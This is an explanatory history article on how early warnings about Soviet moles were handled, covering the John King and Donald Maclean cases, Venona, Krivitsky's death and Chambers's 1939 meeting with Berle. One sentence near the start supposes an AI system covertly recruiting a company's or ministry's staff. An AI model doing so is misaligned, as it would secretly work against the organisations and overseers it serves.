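# Why early warnings about Soviet moles took years to act on: Krivitsky, Chambers and Bentley

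## Who were the informants, and whom did they warn?

Between 1939 and 1945, three people who had worked for Soviet intelligence told British or American officials that people in their governments were passing secrets to Moscow. Walter Krivitsky had been a senior officer of Soviet military intelligence in Western Europe. Whittaker Chambers and Elizabeth Bentley were American former Communists who had carried documents from officials in Washington to Soviet officers. The three warned of moles (people who hold a job in an institution and secretly work for an outside power) in the Foreign Office, the State Department, the Treasury and several wartime agencies. Later evidence confirmed much of what they said, yet most of the people they pointed to kept their posts for years, and courts convicted very few.

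Robert Benson, who wrote a history of the codebreaking programme that supplied much of that later evidence, describes Chambers's early attempts to tell his story as unheeded. The word fits Chambers well enough. It doesn't fit all the warnings, which met quite different fates:

- British officials acted at once when they learned from Krivitsky of John King, a cipher clerk in the Foreign Office, and King was in prison within weeks.
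- Krivitsky also gave MI5 a vague description that seems to fit the diplomat Donald Maclean, and nobody followed it to him.
- Chambers gave names to an Assistant Secretary of State, Adolf Berle, in 1939, and for years Berle did not pass them to the people whose job was to investigate them.
- Bentley had the FBI's full attention within days, and the investigation still led to no espionage prosecutions.

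It isn't obvious that a single explanation can account for the delay in all of these cases. A similar question may some day arise if a company or ministry hears that an AI system has recruited one of its staff and has to decide how quickly to believe the report.

### How a Soviet network worked

In a Soviet network of the period, a source, usually a mole, took papers out of the office or copied them. A courier collected the papers, brought the source money and instructions, and delivered the papers to a handler, the intelligence officer who directed the source. The handler then sent the material to Moscow. Urgent messages went as enciphered cables over ordinary commercial telegraph lines (Benson and Warner, *Venona*, 1996), while bulky reports and documents travelled in the diplomatic pouch.

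For roughly three years, Bentley was the courier for the group around Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, a government economist in Washington. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, described the group's work to the White House in letters that appear in the CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage*. Officials in several departments gave papers to Silvermaster, and his household photographed them in a basement laboratory. About every two weeks, Bentley collected the undeveloped film, on average forty rolls.

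Two services ran such chains, the NKVD and the GRU. The NKVD was Stalin's secret police and had a foreign intelligence arm. Its name changed often, so older documents call it the OGPU and later ones the KGB. The GRU was the intelligence directorate of the Red Army. Before the war, the GRU was busier in the United States than the NKVD. In 1940 its New York office sent three cables for every one from the NKVD's office, and in 1941, by Benson and Warner's count, the ratio was reversed. During the war the NKVD gradually took over many of the GRU's sources.

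Even a single Soviet service kept its networks separate. Krivitsky told Loy Henderson of the State Department in March 1939 that the secret police had two branches in the United States. Someone of low diplomatic rank, or none, ran one from the Soviet embassy. The head of the other lived in New York and had no connection with the embassy branch, and both reported directly to Moscow. Officers without official cover, the "illegals", usually lived under false names. So someone who left one branch could reveal a great deal about it but rather little about the rest of Soviet intelligence.

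Moscow also tried to limit what any one member could give away. Bentley told the FBI of a plan in which six sources would work without knowing of each other, each handing papers to a courier whose identity he did not know. Two intermediaries would each collect the papers from three sources. One person at the top, the "pole", normally a Russian, would know everybody. A courier who defected from such a network could expose very few people.

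The Washington groups of Bentley's day were more loosely organized. Their leaders collected material for the whole group and occasionally held meetings, and Bentley, as courier, learned many names. She gave the FBI more than 150. Moscow was introducing the stricter system just as she lost her place in the old one. The Communist Party of the United States contributed to the looseness because it supplied most of the recruits, and people who had met through the Party tended to know each other. FBI analysts thought the Party gave Soviet intelligence its one clear advantage over every other foreign service in the country, but it was probably also why a defecting courier had so much to tell.

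### The purges and the murder of Ignace Reiss

In the late 1930s Stalin had many of the old leaders of the Russian Revolution tried and shot, and in 1937 the killing spread to the army and the intelligence services. Officers abroad were ordered home and had good reason to think they would not survive the trip. Alexander Orlov, an NKVD officer who fled to America, later claimed that the service shot more than 3,000 of its own officers in 1937 alone, though a defector's figure deserves some caution. Refusing to return was also dangerous. Soviet law made defection a capital crime, and relatives faced confiscation of their property and five to ten years' confinement, according to Spartacus Educational's *Ignaz Reiss*.

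Ignace Reiss, a close friend of Krivitsky's, had worked for Soviet intelligence in Western Europe for years. On 17 July 1937, disgusted by the Moscow trials, he wrote to the Central Committee in Moscow to announce his break, as Trotsky (1937) told American readers that autumn. Dewar (1951) prints part of the letter in *Assassins at Large*. Reiss enclosed the Order of the Red Banner he had won in 1928, because he thought it beneath his dignity to wear it alongside the regime's hangmen.

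Seven weeks later, on 4 September, Soviet agents killed him near Lausanne. His widow wrote in *Ignace Reiss* (Reiss, 1938) that the NKVD's chief had used a friend and colleague of many years to do it. Trotsky identified the friend as Gertrude Schildbach, an agent stationed in Rome. The killing showed anyone else thinking of leaving that a principled letter of resignation could be fatal and that old friends might be part of the danger.

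### Krivitsky, Chambers and Bentley

Krivitsky, born Samuel Ginzberg, had served in military intelligence since about 1919. According to the State Department's later summary of his career, he became military intelligence chief for Western Europe in 1935. Late in 1937, after Reiss's murder, Moscow ordered him home and he refused. He spent a year in France and reached the United States in November 1938. He knew first-hand his own networks on the Continent, the structure and methods of the service, and many of its officers. The moles in Britain belonged to NKVD colleagues, from whom he had picked up only a name in King's case and a few biographical details in others.

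Krivitsky first spoke to the State Department on 10 January 1939. *Defection and Debriefing (I)* (2023) covers the four weeks in which MI5 questioned him in London a year later. He was frightened for most of this time, with good reason. In March 1939 an NKVD agent named Sergei Bassoff confronted him in a New York café and remarked that killing him would probably bring only a couple of years in jail. On 10 February 1941 a chambermaid found Krivitsky shot dead in a Washington hotel room with the door latched from the inside. The police ruled his death a suicide, but several of his friends thought it was murder, and the evidence doesn't settle the matter. After his death, nobody could ask him the follow-up questions that several of his descriptions badly needed.

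Chambers was an American writer and Party member who held no Soviet rank but served the GRU as a courier in Washington in the 1930s. He broke in 1938, the year after Reiss's murder, because he was disillusioned with Stalin's regime and feared what it did to its own people. He had first-hand knowledge of the officials whose papers he had carried and the people he had worked with underground. He knew of other Communists in government only through Party talk, and his information stopped in 1938. It was a year old when he saw Berle in September 1939, four years old when FBI agents first interviewed him in 1942, and seven years old when they finally questioned him at length in May 1945, by which time he was an editor at *Time* magazine. Krivitsky had helped persuade him to talk, and Chambers later recalled him saying that in their time informing had become a duty.

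Bentley was the last of the three to come forward and knew the most. She was a Vassar graduate who had briefly belonged to a Fascist student group in Florence before joining the American Communist Party in 1935 or 1936. In October 1938 she met Jacob Golos, a Party official who ran sources for the NKVD using a travel and shipping firm as cover. She became his lover, his courier and eventually his deputy. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Elizabeth Bentley*, FBI agents saw her with Golos, suspected her and followed her until 20 August 1941. By her own account, she had begun regular courier runs that summer, so the FBI seems to have stopped following her at about the time it could have observed them.

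Golos died in November 1943 and Bentley took over his network. The NKVD wanted professionals in charge, and by the end of 1944 its officers had taken over nearly all her sources. She was angry at the Russians, drinking heavily and afraid; the purges do little to explain her break. In November 1945 she gave the FBI a full account of 108 signed pages. She had dealt in person with Silvermaster and with Victor Perlo, who led a second Washington group, and had carried their material herself. For many of Silvermaster's sources, her only evidence was what he and his wife had told her. She also could not say who had received the material she brought to Golos.

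### Who was responsible for catching spies

In 1931 a British committee gave MI5, the domestic Security Service, sole charge of the Communist threat inside the country, and limited SIS, the foreign intelligence service, to gathering intelligence abroad, as Coldspur's *The Chapter on Methodology* relates. A mole in London whose handler worked out of Paris or The Hague was a problem for both services. The Foreign Office, which employed King and Maclean, had its own staff to look after, and in practice MI5 could do little about a diplomat without the Foreign Office's cooperation.

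MI5 was small, and its head, Vernon Kell, thought the Soviet problem was under control. Its agent Olga Gray had got a job as secretary to the leader of the British Communist Party and exposed a spy ring in the Woolwich Arsenal. After that success, Kell told French colleagues in January 1939 that Soviet activity in England was "non-existent". According to Andrew, in *The Soviet threat between the wars*, MI5 did not know that since the mid-1930s Soviet intelligence had been recruiting bright sympathisers at the leading universities and telling them to cut all ties with other Communists. MI5 found spies by watching the Party, so it was badly placed to find recruits who had cut those ties. Five of them, all Cambridge men, including Maclean, became the most damaging Soviet moles in Britain.

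The American arrangements were newer. Until the summer of 1939, an informal committee of six departments, including the State Department, received reports of espionage and passed them to one investigating agency or another. The Attorney General, Frank Murphy, advised President Roosevelt that this was "neither effective nor desirable". On 26 June Roosevelt gave the work exclusively to the FBI, the Army's Military Intelligence Division and the Office of Naval Intelligence. Other government investigators were to refer anything bearing even indirectly on espionage to the nearest FBI office immediately. The State Department thus had no investigating role when Chambers came to see Berle ten weeks later, though it was still the natural place to take a story about diplomats.

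Benson and Warner conclude that nobody outside the Oval Office put all the intelligence about Soviet espionage together. In August 1943 the FBI received an anonymous letter in Russian that named eleven Soviet intelligence officers in North America. Its agents judged the letter largely accurate, but the FBI apparently gave no other agency a copy until after the war. The Office of Strategic Services, the wartime foreign intelligence agency, had a counterintelligence branch, but it worked against the Axis and had no authority on American soil. Benson and Warner also think that Krivitsky, Chambers and Orlov could all have given the FBI fairly current information if federal officials had protected them and questioned them in depth. The FBI did not learn of Orlov, who had good reason to hide, until he published his story in *Life* in 1953.

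### Venona

Venona, the American programme that partly decrypted Soviet intelligence cables, provides the main independent check on what the three informants said. Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence ordered the work in February 1943 to find out whether Stalin was seeking a separate peace with Germany, according to Haynes and Klehr's *Venona* (2017). A Soviet clerk turned each word or phrase into a four-digit number from a codebook, then added random digits from a page of a "one-time pad" shared only with the recipient. This encryption is unbreakable if no page is reused, but in early 1942 the Soviet cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages. When two messages shared a page, an analyst could subtract one from the other to cancel the random digits, leaving a hard but solvable puzzle about the codebook. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, began reading parts of NKVD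 messages in 1946, and the Army told the FBI around September 1947. Analysts eventually translated some 3,000 messages. Benson reports that they could read 49 per cent of the NKVD's cables from New York to Moscow for 1944, but only 15 per cent for 1943 and 1.8 per cent for 1942. Sources mostly appear under cover names, so someone still had to work out who each one was. The government kept the programme out of court and secret until 1995. The cables date from 1940 to 1948, so they could not have helped officials assess Krivitsky's or Chambers's claims in 1939.

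### Timeline, 1937 to 1951

Most of these dates come from Benson and Warner's chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September 1937 | Soviet agents murder Ignace Reiss near Lausanne; Krivitsky breaks with Moscow before the year is out |
| 1938 | Chambers leaves his network |
| 10 January 1939 | Krivitsky talks to the State Department for the first time |
| September 1939 | Chambers gives names to Adolf Berle; the British authorities catch John King |
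| January–February 1940 | MI5 questions Krivitsky in London |
| 10 February 1941 | Krivitsky dies in a Washington hotel |
| 1942 and May 1945 | FBI agents interview Chambers, the second time at length |
| 7 November 1945 | Bentley gives the FBI her first long interview |
| About 1 September 1947 | The Army tells the FBI that it is reading Soviet cables |
| 31 July and 3 August 1948 | Bentley and then Chambers testify in public before a committee of Congress |
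| 21 January 1950 | A jury convicts Alger Hiss, a former State Department official whom Chambers had named, of perjury |
| 25 May 1951 | Maclean flees Britain with Guy Burgess, another of the Cambridge moles |

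## Why was John King caught within weeks and Donald Maclean only after eleven years?

Krivitsky knew of two Soviet sources in the Foreign Office, and British officials heard about both in September 1939. He could give a surname for one, but for the other he had some second-hand remarks about the man's background and a good memory of papers he had seen in Moscow. Both leads came from him and went to the same officials, so the two cases are about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers.

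### A clerk with a surname

John Herbert King was a cipher clerk with money troubles whom the Foreign Office hired temporarily in 1934 and sent to Geneva with the British delegation to the League of Nations. There Henri Pieck, a Dutch artist who secretly worked for Soviet intelligence, identified him as a likely recruit. According to The National Archives' *John Herbert KING, alias 'MAG'*, a catalogue summary of MI5's file, Pieck pretended that a Dutch bank wanted the information for commercial advantage. King returned to London early in 1935, and Pieck ran him on visits from Holland until 1936, when Moscow transferred King to Theodor Maly, one of its illegals, because of security worries. King gave Maly copies of Foreign Office telegrams until June 1937. Moscow then recalled Maly and shot him, which left King without a contact.

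Krivitsky had come closer to King's case than to any other in Britain. Pieck worked for him in The Hague. In 1935 Moscow wanted Krivitsky to handle King himself, but Maly travelled to The Hague that December and talked him out of it. These details come from *Donald Maclean's Handiwork* on Coldspur, a site Antony Percy writes and publishes himself. He uses it to argue that MI5 and SIS mishandled the Soviet moles and then obscured the record. His inferences need some care, but he quotes the British files at length.

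Krivitsky told in confidence what he knew about the Foreign Office spies to Isaac Don Levine, the journalist who ghost-wrote his magazine articles. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war and eleven days after the Nazi-Soviet pact, Levine took the story to the British embassy in Washington without telling Krivitsky. Victor Mallet, the chargé d'affaires, cabled Alexander Cadogan, the Foreign Office's permanent head. Cadogan passed the matter to Gladwyn Jebb, who dealt with the intelligence services. Levine later claimed that he had dealt only with the ambassador, Lord Lothian, until London confirmed that King was a spy, but Coldspur finds that the cables contradict him.

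British officials had a low opinion of Krivitsky. In May, Foreign Office officials read the first of his articles, which claimed that Stalin wanted an understanding with Hitler, and one of them wrote "mostly twaddle" on the file. The Nazi-Soviet pact in August supported that claim, but at the end of October Valentine Vivian, a senior counter-intelligence officer at SIS, still called him "a person of very doubtful genuineness" and remarked that King's record had looked quite impeccable. Coldspur's *Two Cambridge Spies* quotes Vivian's report, which is also the main source for what happened next.

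The sceptics could easily check this claim, because there was a Captain King in the Communications Department. On 4 September his superiors learned that he was the man in question. They sent him on leave until the 25th and had him watched. On 15 September Conrad Parlanti, Pieck's business partner in London, came forward with suspicions about Pieck and described a man like King who had given Pieck information. The National Archives summary treats the timing as a coincidence. Parlanti had no connection with Krivitsky, so he provided the independent corroboration that a distrusted defector's accusation most needs.

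Investigators questioned a colleague of King's named Oake on the 25th and King the next day. King then went to see his mistress, Helen Wilkie, which somehow gave him away, and they charged him that day. They had also found payments to him from the Narodny Bank, a Soviet bank in London. He at first denied that anyone had photographed secret documents, but then confessed. A court tried him in secret under emergency wartime regulations and sentenced him to ten years on 18 October, 45 days after Levine's visit to the embassy.

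Some of these dates are uncertain. Cadogan wrote in his diary on 15 September that King was already being interrogated, eleven days before the interrogation began by Vivian's account. The first volume of King's MI5 file might have settled the point, but it no longer exists. Notes on related files attribute the loss to fire or enemy action, which Percy finds suspicious because bombs were unlikely to destroy one volume and spare the rest. Percy may be right, but German bombs did hit MI5's offices at Wormwood Scrubs in September 1940 and burn some records, so the loss could also be innocent.

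The two services were also slower than the forty-five days suggest, because they already knew much of the story. Jack Hooper, who had worked for SIS, heard about the Foreign Office documents from Pieck himself, but when he tried to pass this on, SIS officers treated him, in Vivian's words, "with coldness, even derision". By March 1938 Vivian was writing to MI5 that Pieck had regularly borrowed documents from Foreign Office contacts and photographed them with a Leica at an office near Buckingham Gate. MI5 also knew that Pieck had met Foreign Office clerks in Geneva, and it could have identified them. According to Coldspur, nobody questioned a suspect or tightened security. The services had a fairly detailed description of the King case for at least eighteen months, but moved only when somebody gave them a name, and then within a day or so.

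### What Krivitsky knew about the second man

Donald Maclean, the son of a Liberal cabinet minister from a Scottish family, went to Gresham's School in Norfolk and then to Cambridge before joining the Diplomatic Service in 1935. Harold Macmillan, the Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons in November 1955 (Hansard) that Maclean had shown conspicuous ability in a very severe examination and that his college had given him an exceptionally good report that did not mention his far-left views. By early 1936 Maclean was supplying Foreign Office papers to Arnold Deutsch, the illegal who recruited several of the Cambridge moles.

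The lead to Maclean was garbled by the time it reached London. In the only surviving memorandum from Mallet to Jebb, Mallet described a Scotsman of very good family who was a well-known painter, perhaps also a sculptor, and who had some part in getting arms to Spain. The painter who had tried to buy arms for Spain was Pieck, King's recruiter. Somebody between Krivitsky and Jebb had combined the descriptions of Pieck and Maclean. The story had gone through at least two intermediaries by then, and a reader of one message took the letter "K", which stood for Krivitsky, to mean King.

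MI5 brought Krivitsky to London in January 1940, under the name of Thomas, to question him in person. He was nervous about coming because he had apparently been in Britain once before on a false passport and thought he might be arrested for it. He also didn't know that Levine had already talked, so when MI5 told him that King was in prison, he overestimated how good British intelligence was.

Jane Archer of MI5 did much of the questioning. Under her maiden name, Sissmore, she had prepared the case against Percy Glading and his Woolwich Arsenal spy ring. Percy's account, which is hard on most of MI5, calls her its most capable counter-espionage officer. She checked what Krivitsky told her against MI5's records as she went along. Kevin Quinlan gives an example in *Defection and Debriefing (II)* (2023). Krivitsky remembered an Austrian illegal called "Alfred" Deutsch, who had a doctorate in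 chemistry, had arrived in 1933 or 1934, and had later brought over his wife, child and mother-in-law. Deutsch had travelled under his own surname, so Archer could look up his entry in police files and establish that his first name was Arnold. She then searched MI5's registry for his codename, "Stefan", and found an old record of a telephone call between an unidentified Stefan and the second secretary of the Soviet embassy.

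Krivitsky insisted that Deutsch, and after him Maly, had run an important source with access to the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body in which ministers and service chiefs planned for war. He called this the "Imperial Council" source. He had seen material from it three times in Moscow in 1936 and 1937. The last time, his friend Abram Slutsky, the NKVD's foreign intelligence chief, handed him the latest book of extracts.

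In early February 1940 Archer tested Krivitsky's memory. She showed him photographs of a Committee of Imperial Defence document, including its cover and the section on the Soviet Union. He recognised the cover at once and said he had seen it several times in Moscow, white on black, in the office of the man who received the material, but he did not recognise the text. She then showed him part of a very secret SIS paper dated 25 February 1937. He read a few lines and said, "this is the document".

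This was a far better clue than anything he could say about the man's background. The SIS paper, "Soviet Foreign Policy During 1936", had a reference number and a circulation list, which showed that SIS had sent it to the Foreign Office's Northern Department, a Mr Leigh in the Foreign Office, three sections of the War Office, the Admiralty and MI5. Krivitsky had left Moscow for the last time on 22 May 1937, so the leak had happened within a three-month window. An investigator could have listed the people who might have handled both that paper and the Committee's documents.

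Maclean might not have been on the list of recipients, though, because he worked in the Western Department, which SIS had not included in the circulation. Coldspur describes security there as notoriously lax and says that he could help himself to SIS reports as well as telegrams. To find him, an investigator would have had to look beyond the official recipients and ask who else in the building could borrow the paper.

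According to Spartacus Educational's *Military Intelligence (MI5)*, Krivitsky also gave MI5 a hint about another mole, a journalist who had worked for a British newspaper during the Spanish Civil War. Later writers took this to be Kim Philby, another of the Cambridge moles, who had reported from Franco's side for *The Times*. MI5 could have compiled a list of British correspondents in Spain in an afternoon or two. Philby was still a journalist when Krivitsky gave the hint and joined SIS that summer.

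### Which clues did MI5 have?

Popular accounts make Krivitsky's description of Maclean sound much more useful than it was. They say he told the British about a dashing Scot who smoked a pipe, wore a cape and moved in artistic circles, which makes it seem astonishing that nobody thought of Maclean. But most of these details can't be traced to anything Krivitsky told MI5. Archer's report on him, which his biographer Gary Kern published in 2004, does not mention a cape.

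Coldspur has traced each detail about the second agent back to whoever first wrote it down. Levine wrote in 1948 that the agent was of Scottish origin with an artistic background, and he told a Senate committee much the same in 1956. The American journalist Flora Lewis added the pipe and the cape in 1966, without giving a source. In 1973 Levine claimed that Krivitsky could describe the man's appearance, though Krivitsky never told his questioners that he could. Andrew Boyle repeated the cape in *The Climate of Treason* in 1979, citing unspecified American files. John Costello wrote in 1988 that the man had "Bohemian" habits, citing articles that don't mention them.

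The detail of the cape somewhat predates Lewis's article. The Press, in *SPY IN FOREIGN OFFICE* (1956), reported from London that Krivitsky had described a Scotsman of artistic tastes who habitually wore a cloak. The report appeared in June 1956, just after Levine's Senate testimony and five years after Maclean's flight had made him famous. By then anyone who told the story knew whom the description was supposed to fit, and that probably influenced how they told it.

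| Clue | Earliest known record | Did it fit Maclean? |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Committee of Imperial Defence papers and the SIS paper of February 1937 | Archer's notes, February 1940 | Yes |
| Handled by Deutsch, then Maly | MI5's debriefing, 1940 | Yes |
| Idealist who took no money | Krivitsky's statements to the British | Yes |
| Educated at Eton and Oxford | Krivitsky's statements to the British | No: Gresham's and Cambridge |
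| Scotsman of very good family | Mallet's memorandum to Jebb, 1939 | Roughly |
| Well-known painter, perhaps a sculptor | Mallet's memorandum to Jebb, 1939 | No: the painter was Pieck |
| Artistic background or interests | Levine, 1948 | Doubtful, and perhaps a trace of Pieck |
| Cloak or cape | Press reports, June 1956 | Unknown |
| Pipe | Flora Lewis, 1966 | Of little use, since so many civil servants smoked one |

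So in 1940 MI5 had a strong documentary clue, two handlers who had left the country, and a short biography with a serious mistake.

### How one false clue can hide the right man

Some invented numbers show how much damage "Eton and Oxford" could do. Suppose that 200 officials might have had access to Committee of Imperial Defence papers, and that the investigators have four clues about the spy:

- He could have seen the SIS paper, as a quarter of the officials could.
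- He comes from a good family, as 40 per cent of them do.
- His family is Scottish, which is true of 15 per cent.
- He went to Eton and Oxford, as a fifth of them did.

The first three clues are correct and the last is false. Treating the clues as independent keeps the arithmetic simple, although people from good families were more likely to go to Eton.

If the investigators use the clues as strict filters, the first three shrink the pool from 200 to 50, then to 20, then to about 4, including the spy. The fourth removes him and leaves about one man, who is innocent. This man fits everything the investigators were told, and nothing in the result shows that they have made a mistake.

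Suppose instead that they give each official one point for every clue he fits. On the same numbers, the innocent Etonian scores four and about nine others, including the spy, score three. They then have about ten personnel files to read instead of 200.

Maclean isn't at the top of the list, and his position depends on how far the investigators trust the clue about the spy's education. If they think it has a four-in-five chance of being right, a man who fits it becomes 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely to be the spy, and a man who doesn't becomes 0.2/0.8 = one quarter as likely. The innocent Etonian then looks sixteen times as suspicious as Maclean. If they give it only a two-in-five chance, the factors are 0.4/0.2 = 2 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the Etonian looks less than three times as suspicious. Two in five seems the more reasonable estimate. Krivitsky spoke no English in the mid-1930s, there is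 no good evidence that he ever met Maclean, and he was repeating what Soviet colleagues had told him about an Englishman's schooling.

The Etonian Krivitsky described may have been a real, innocent man. On 5 February 1940 Archer reported to Vivian that she had asked Krivitsky whether anyone had ever mentioned that the source was the stepson of a senior official, and that the word "stepson" had certainly stirred some memory in him. Sir Robert Vansittart, Cadogan's predecessor at the Foreign Office, had a stepson named Colville Barclay. In January 1945 Guy Liddell of MI5 wrote in his diary that Archer remembered a certain man as possibly the agent Krivitsky had described. Censors blacked out the name, but Nigel West's 2005 edition of the diaries gives it as Barclay. The writer Peter Day described Barclay as Scottish, aristocratic, artistic and educated at Eton and Oxford. Coldspur, which sets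 all this out, notes that Day gave no precise reference and that Barclay's name is absent from the report Kern published.

If Barclay was the suspect, he fitted the description better than Maclean did. He told Day in 2003 that nobody had ever questioned him. Archer's question may also have reminded Krivitsky of something else. Maclean, whose father had died in 1932, had a Soviet codename that meant "orphan".

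### What MI5 did with the lead

For several years MI5 did very little about Krivitsky's "Imperial Council" source. In 1940 the government dismissed the service's head, Vernon Kell, and put a new layer of management on top of it. Officers had thousands of internment decisions to make and were worried about a German invasion. Archer lost her post as the leading specialist on Soviet espionage to her subordinate Roger Hollis, whose section concentrated on Communists in factories. MI5 and SIS officers occasionally wrote to each other about Krivitsky and tried to contact him in Canada, where he spent most of the year. Coldspur finds no sign that anyone pursued the source.

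After Krivitsky's death in February 1941, an MI5 officer named Pilkington looked for an architect who had once gone with Parlanti to visit Pieck in Paris. He found the architect in Cambridge and interviewed him, but learned nothing useful. That June, Germany invaded the Soviet Union, which then became Britain's ally. Two years later, another officer checked whether Pieck was still on the blacklist of dangerous Communists.

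The next real attempt came in September 1946, when Michael Serpell of MI5 wrote a long paper on whether Pieck had also handled the second source. Pieck was a natural candidate because he was the one Soviet recruiter MI5 could connect with Foreign Office staff, but the dates made this unlikely. Krivitsky had said the source became active in 1936, and Pieck had left Britain that February and stayed away until late 1937. Krivitsky had also told Archer in 1940 that Deutsch and Maly ran the man. Serpell's colleague John Marriott argued for dropping the inquiry, and he seems to have prevailed during 1947. To get information from Holland, Serpell had to go through SIS, where he dealt with Philby.

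In April 1950 MI5 finally questioned Pieck in London. He said he had never controlled a second man in the Foreign Office but had heard of one from Krivitsky, who told him they could get the same material from somebody else at a tenth of the price. MI5 reluctantly believed him, after spending four years on a theory that its own notes from 1940 gave good reason to doubt.

When the Foreign Office finally admitted the King case in 1956, it said that there had been an investigation at the time and that the information was "too weak to point to anybody". As far as the biographical details go, that is a defensible answer to a charge of negligence. The description was second-hand, half wrong and mixed up with somebody else's, so it could have fitted a number of people and may have fitted an innocent one best. MI5 had what Andrew calls "slender pre-war resources", and 1940 was about the worst year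 to ask it for a patient search through the Foreign Office's young men. Quinlan also leaves open whether Krivitsky's information was conclusive enough to have prevented the disaster.

Percy's criticism is strongest on the SIS paper, where the Foreign Office's phrase "too weak" is hard to accept. Archer had got a defector to recognise a specific document with a known circulation, and nobody seems to have listed the people who could have handled it. British and American investigators did this kind of work after 1949 to find out who in the Washington embassy had seen a leaked telegram. In 1951 an MI5 officer found that SIS could no longer trace its file copy of the paper and presumed that somebody had destroyed it, although MI5 still had a copy.

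Percy also blames Krivitsky. He thinks the defector was still a Communist at heart, gave up King because King was a mercenary, and kept his hints about the idealist deliberately vague. This would partly excuse MI5, which is odd given Percy's larger case. The facts can also be explained without this theory. Krivitsky identified Deutsch and picked out the SIS document, and hearsay is enough to explain the mistake about Eton.

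Even a good search might not have led to Maclean's arrest. Investigators had evidence of King's bank payments, and Parlanti, a business partner of King's handler, had come forward. Maclean took no money, and no such witness came forward in his case. If he had denied everything in 1940, MI5 would have had only a list of names and a dubious defector. It could still have asked the Foreign Office to keep him away from sensitive papers, which would have done Britain more good than a trial, but the Foreign Office would have had to sideline one of its most promising young men on suspicion alone.

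Macmillan defended that reluctance in 1955. He told the Commons that action against employees arising "from suspicion and not from proof" may start with good motives but soon degenerates into personal vendettas or tyranny. He also asked members whether they would have excluded a man from public service in the 1930s for having had Communist sympathies as a student, and several called out "No". These are reasonable points about dismissal, but they do much less to excuse a failure to investigate.

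### HOMER

By January 1949 the Venona codebreakers had found evidence that British information had reached Moscow some years earlier. The source's cover name in the cables was HOMER. At first nobody could tell how the information had got out, or even whether the leak was on the British side, and there were very many possible suspects. Macmillan, who could not mention the codebreaking, later told the Commons only that "a report was received".

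Even with the Soviets' own telegrams, MI5 and the FBI took about twenty-seven months to narrow the list of people who could have been HOMER to one. HOMER had travelled from Washington to New York to visit his wife, and in April 1951 the investigators matched those journeys to Maclean, who had served at the Washington embassy from 1944 to 1948. A dated journey is a much better clue than "a Scotsman of good family", because investigators can check it against records made at the time and few people will fit it by chance.

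Krivitsky's old lead reappeared on 28 April 1951, when SIS showed Arthur Martin of MI5 extracts from a file of Vivian's. Martin learned that SIS had identified the document Krivitsky recognised in 1940. An SIS officer passed the description to Carey Foster, who handled security at the Foreign Office. The lead might have started a search eleven years earlier, but now it supported a conclusion that others had reached without it.

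Maclean had risen a long way in the meantime. After Washington he went to Cairo, where he broke down. The Foreign Office gave him five months of medical treatment, then put him in charge of its American Department. Macmillan insisted that nobody had doubted his loyalty before mid-April 1951. Officials then had him watched, but they were in no hurry to confront him. With Venona kept out of court, a prosecution would probably have depended on a confession, as King's largely had. According to Coldspur's *Kim Philby in 1951*, which cites an MI5 file, officials decided on 24 May to postpone his questioning to 18 June.

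Maclean left the next evening, Friday 25 May. Philby, then the SIS representative in Washington, knew about the hunt for HOMER and had warned Maclean through Guy Burgess, whom the embassy had just sent home in disgrace. Burgess collected Maclean from his house in Surrey, and the two men drove to Southampton and took the night boat to Saint-Malo. If the interrogation had been postponed, they escaped more than three weeks before it was due, rather than the weekend before, as many accounts say. The British public did not learn for certain where they had gone until February 1956, when both men appeared before journalists in Moscow.

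### Krivitsky's death

For a year after Krivitsky left London, the British could in principle have questioned him again, until he died in the Bellevue Hotel in Washington on 10 February 1941. MI5's next file on him begins nine days later, according to The National Archives' *Walter J. KRIVITSKY, alias THOMAS*.

The physical evidence mostly favours suicide. Besides the latched door, there were three farewell notes in the room, in English, German and Russian, each addressed to someone Krivitsky knew. He had bought the pistol in Virginia a few days before. He was also frightened and isolated, and had been expecting assassins for more than three years.

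The case for murder rests more on who Krivitsky was. Soviet agents had killed his friend Reiss and, according to Coldspur, had twice tried to kill Krivitsky himself in France. In March 1939 he told Loy Henderson of the State Department that his enemies knew how to kill him and make it look like an accident, and he mentioned a Soviet agent killed by a car in New York in 1935 in suspicious circumstances. The CIA has published Henderson's memorandum. None of the other guests reported hearing a shot, although the pistol had no silencer. Percy considers it almost certain that Stalin's men killed Krivitsky but cites no evidence from the room, and nobody has identified a killer or established how one got out.

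According to Henderson's memorandum, Bassoff, the NKVD agent who confronted Krivitsky in New York that month, also told him that his wife's brothers "had suffered greatly", in a tone that made clear he blamed Krivitsky. People who believe Krivitsky was murdered suppose that someone made a similar threat against his wife and small son to make him write the notes or even fire the shot. Such a threat could also have driven him to kill himself while alone.

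## What happened to the names Whittaker Chambers gave in 1939?

Adolf Berle, an Assistant Secretary of State, hosted Isaac Don Levine and Whittaker Chambers for dinner in Washington the evening before Levine took Krivitsky's story to the British embassy. Chambers, like Krivitsky, was a former Soviet agent, and had stopped carrying documents for the GRU the year before. Levine had thus set off both warnings within about a day. King was in prison by October, but the FBI did not learn of the dinner until May 1942.

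### The dinner on 2 September 1939

Chambers had good reason to keep quiet, since he had been a spy himself and could go to prison for it. The Nazi-Soviet pact changed his mind. According to Ehrman's *A Half-Century of Controversy*, he began to worry about the damage his old networks might still be doing, and he asked through an intermediary, Levine, to see President Roosevelt. The blogger dcdave, in *FDR Winked at Soviet Espionage*, adds that Chambers wanted immunity from prosecution and trusted only the President to give it. A blog is weak evidence, but an FBI informant told a similar story in 1941. Levine could not arrange a meeting with the President, so he went to Berle, an Assistant Secretary of State. Berle told him that his still unnamed witness need not fear prosecution, though Berle had no power to guarantee that.

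Spartacus Educational's *Adolf Berle* quotes Chambers's account of the evening from his memoir, *Witness*. After supper, he and Berle talked on the lawn. Around midnight they went indoors, where Berle made abbreviated notes while Chambers went back over the main points, "after a good many drinks". Chambers remembered Berle saying that the country might be at war within forty-eight hours and needed "clean services" first. Chambers assumed that the notes were an outline for further conversations and an investigation.

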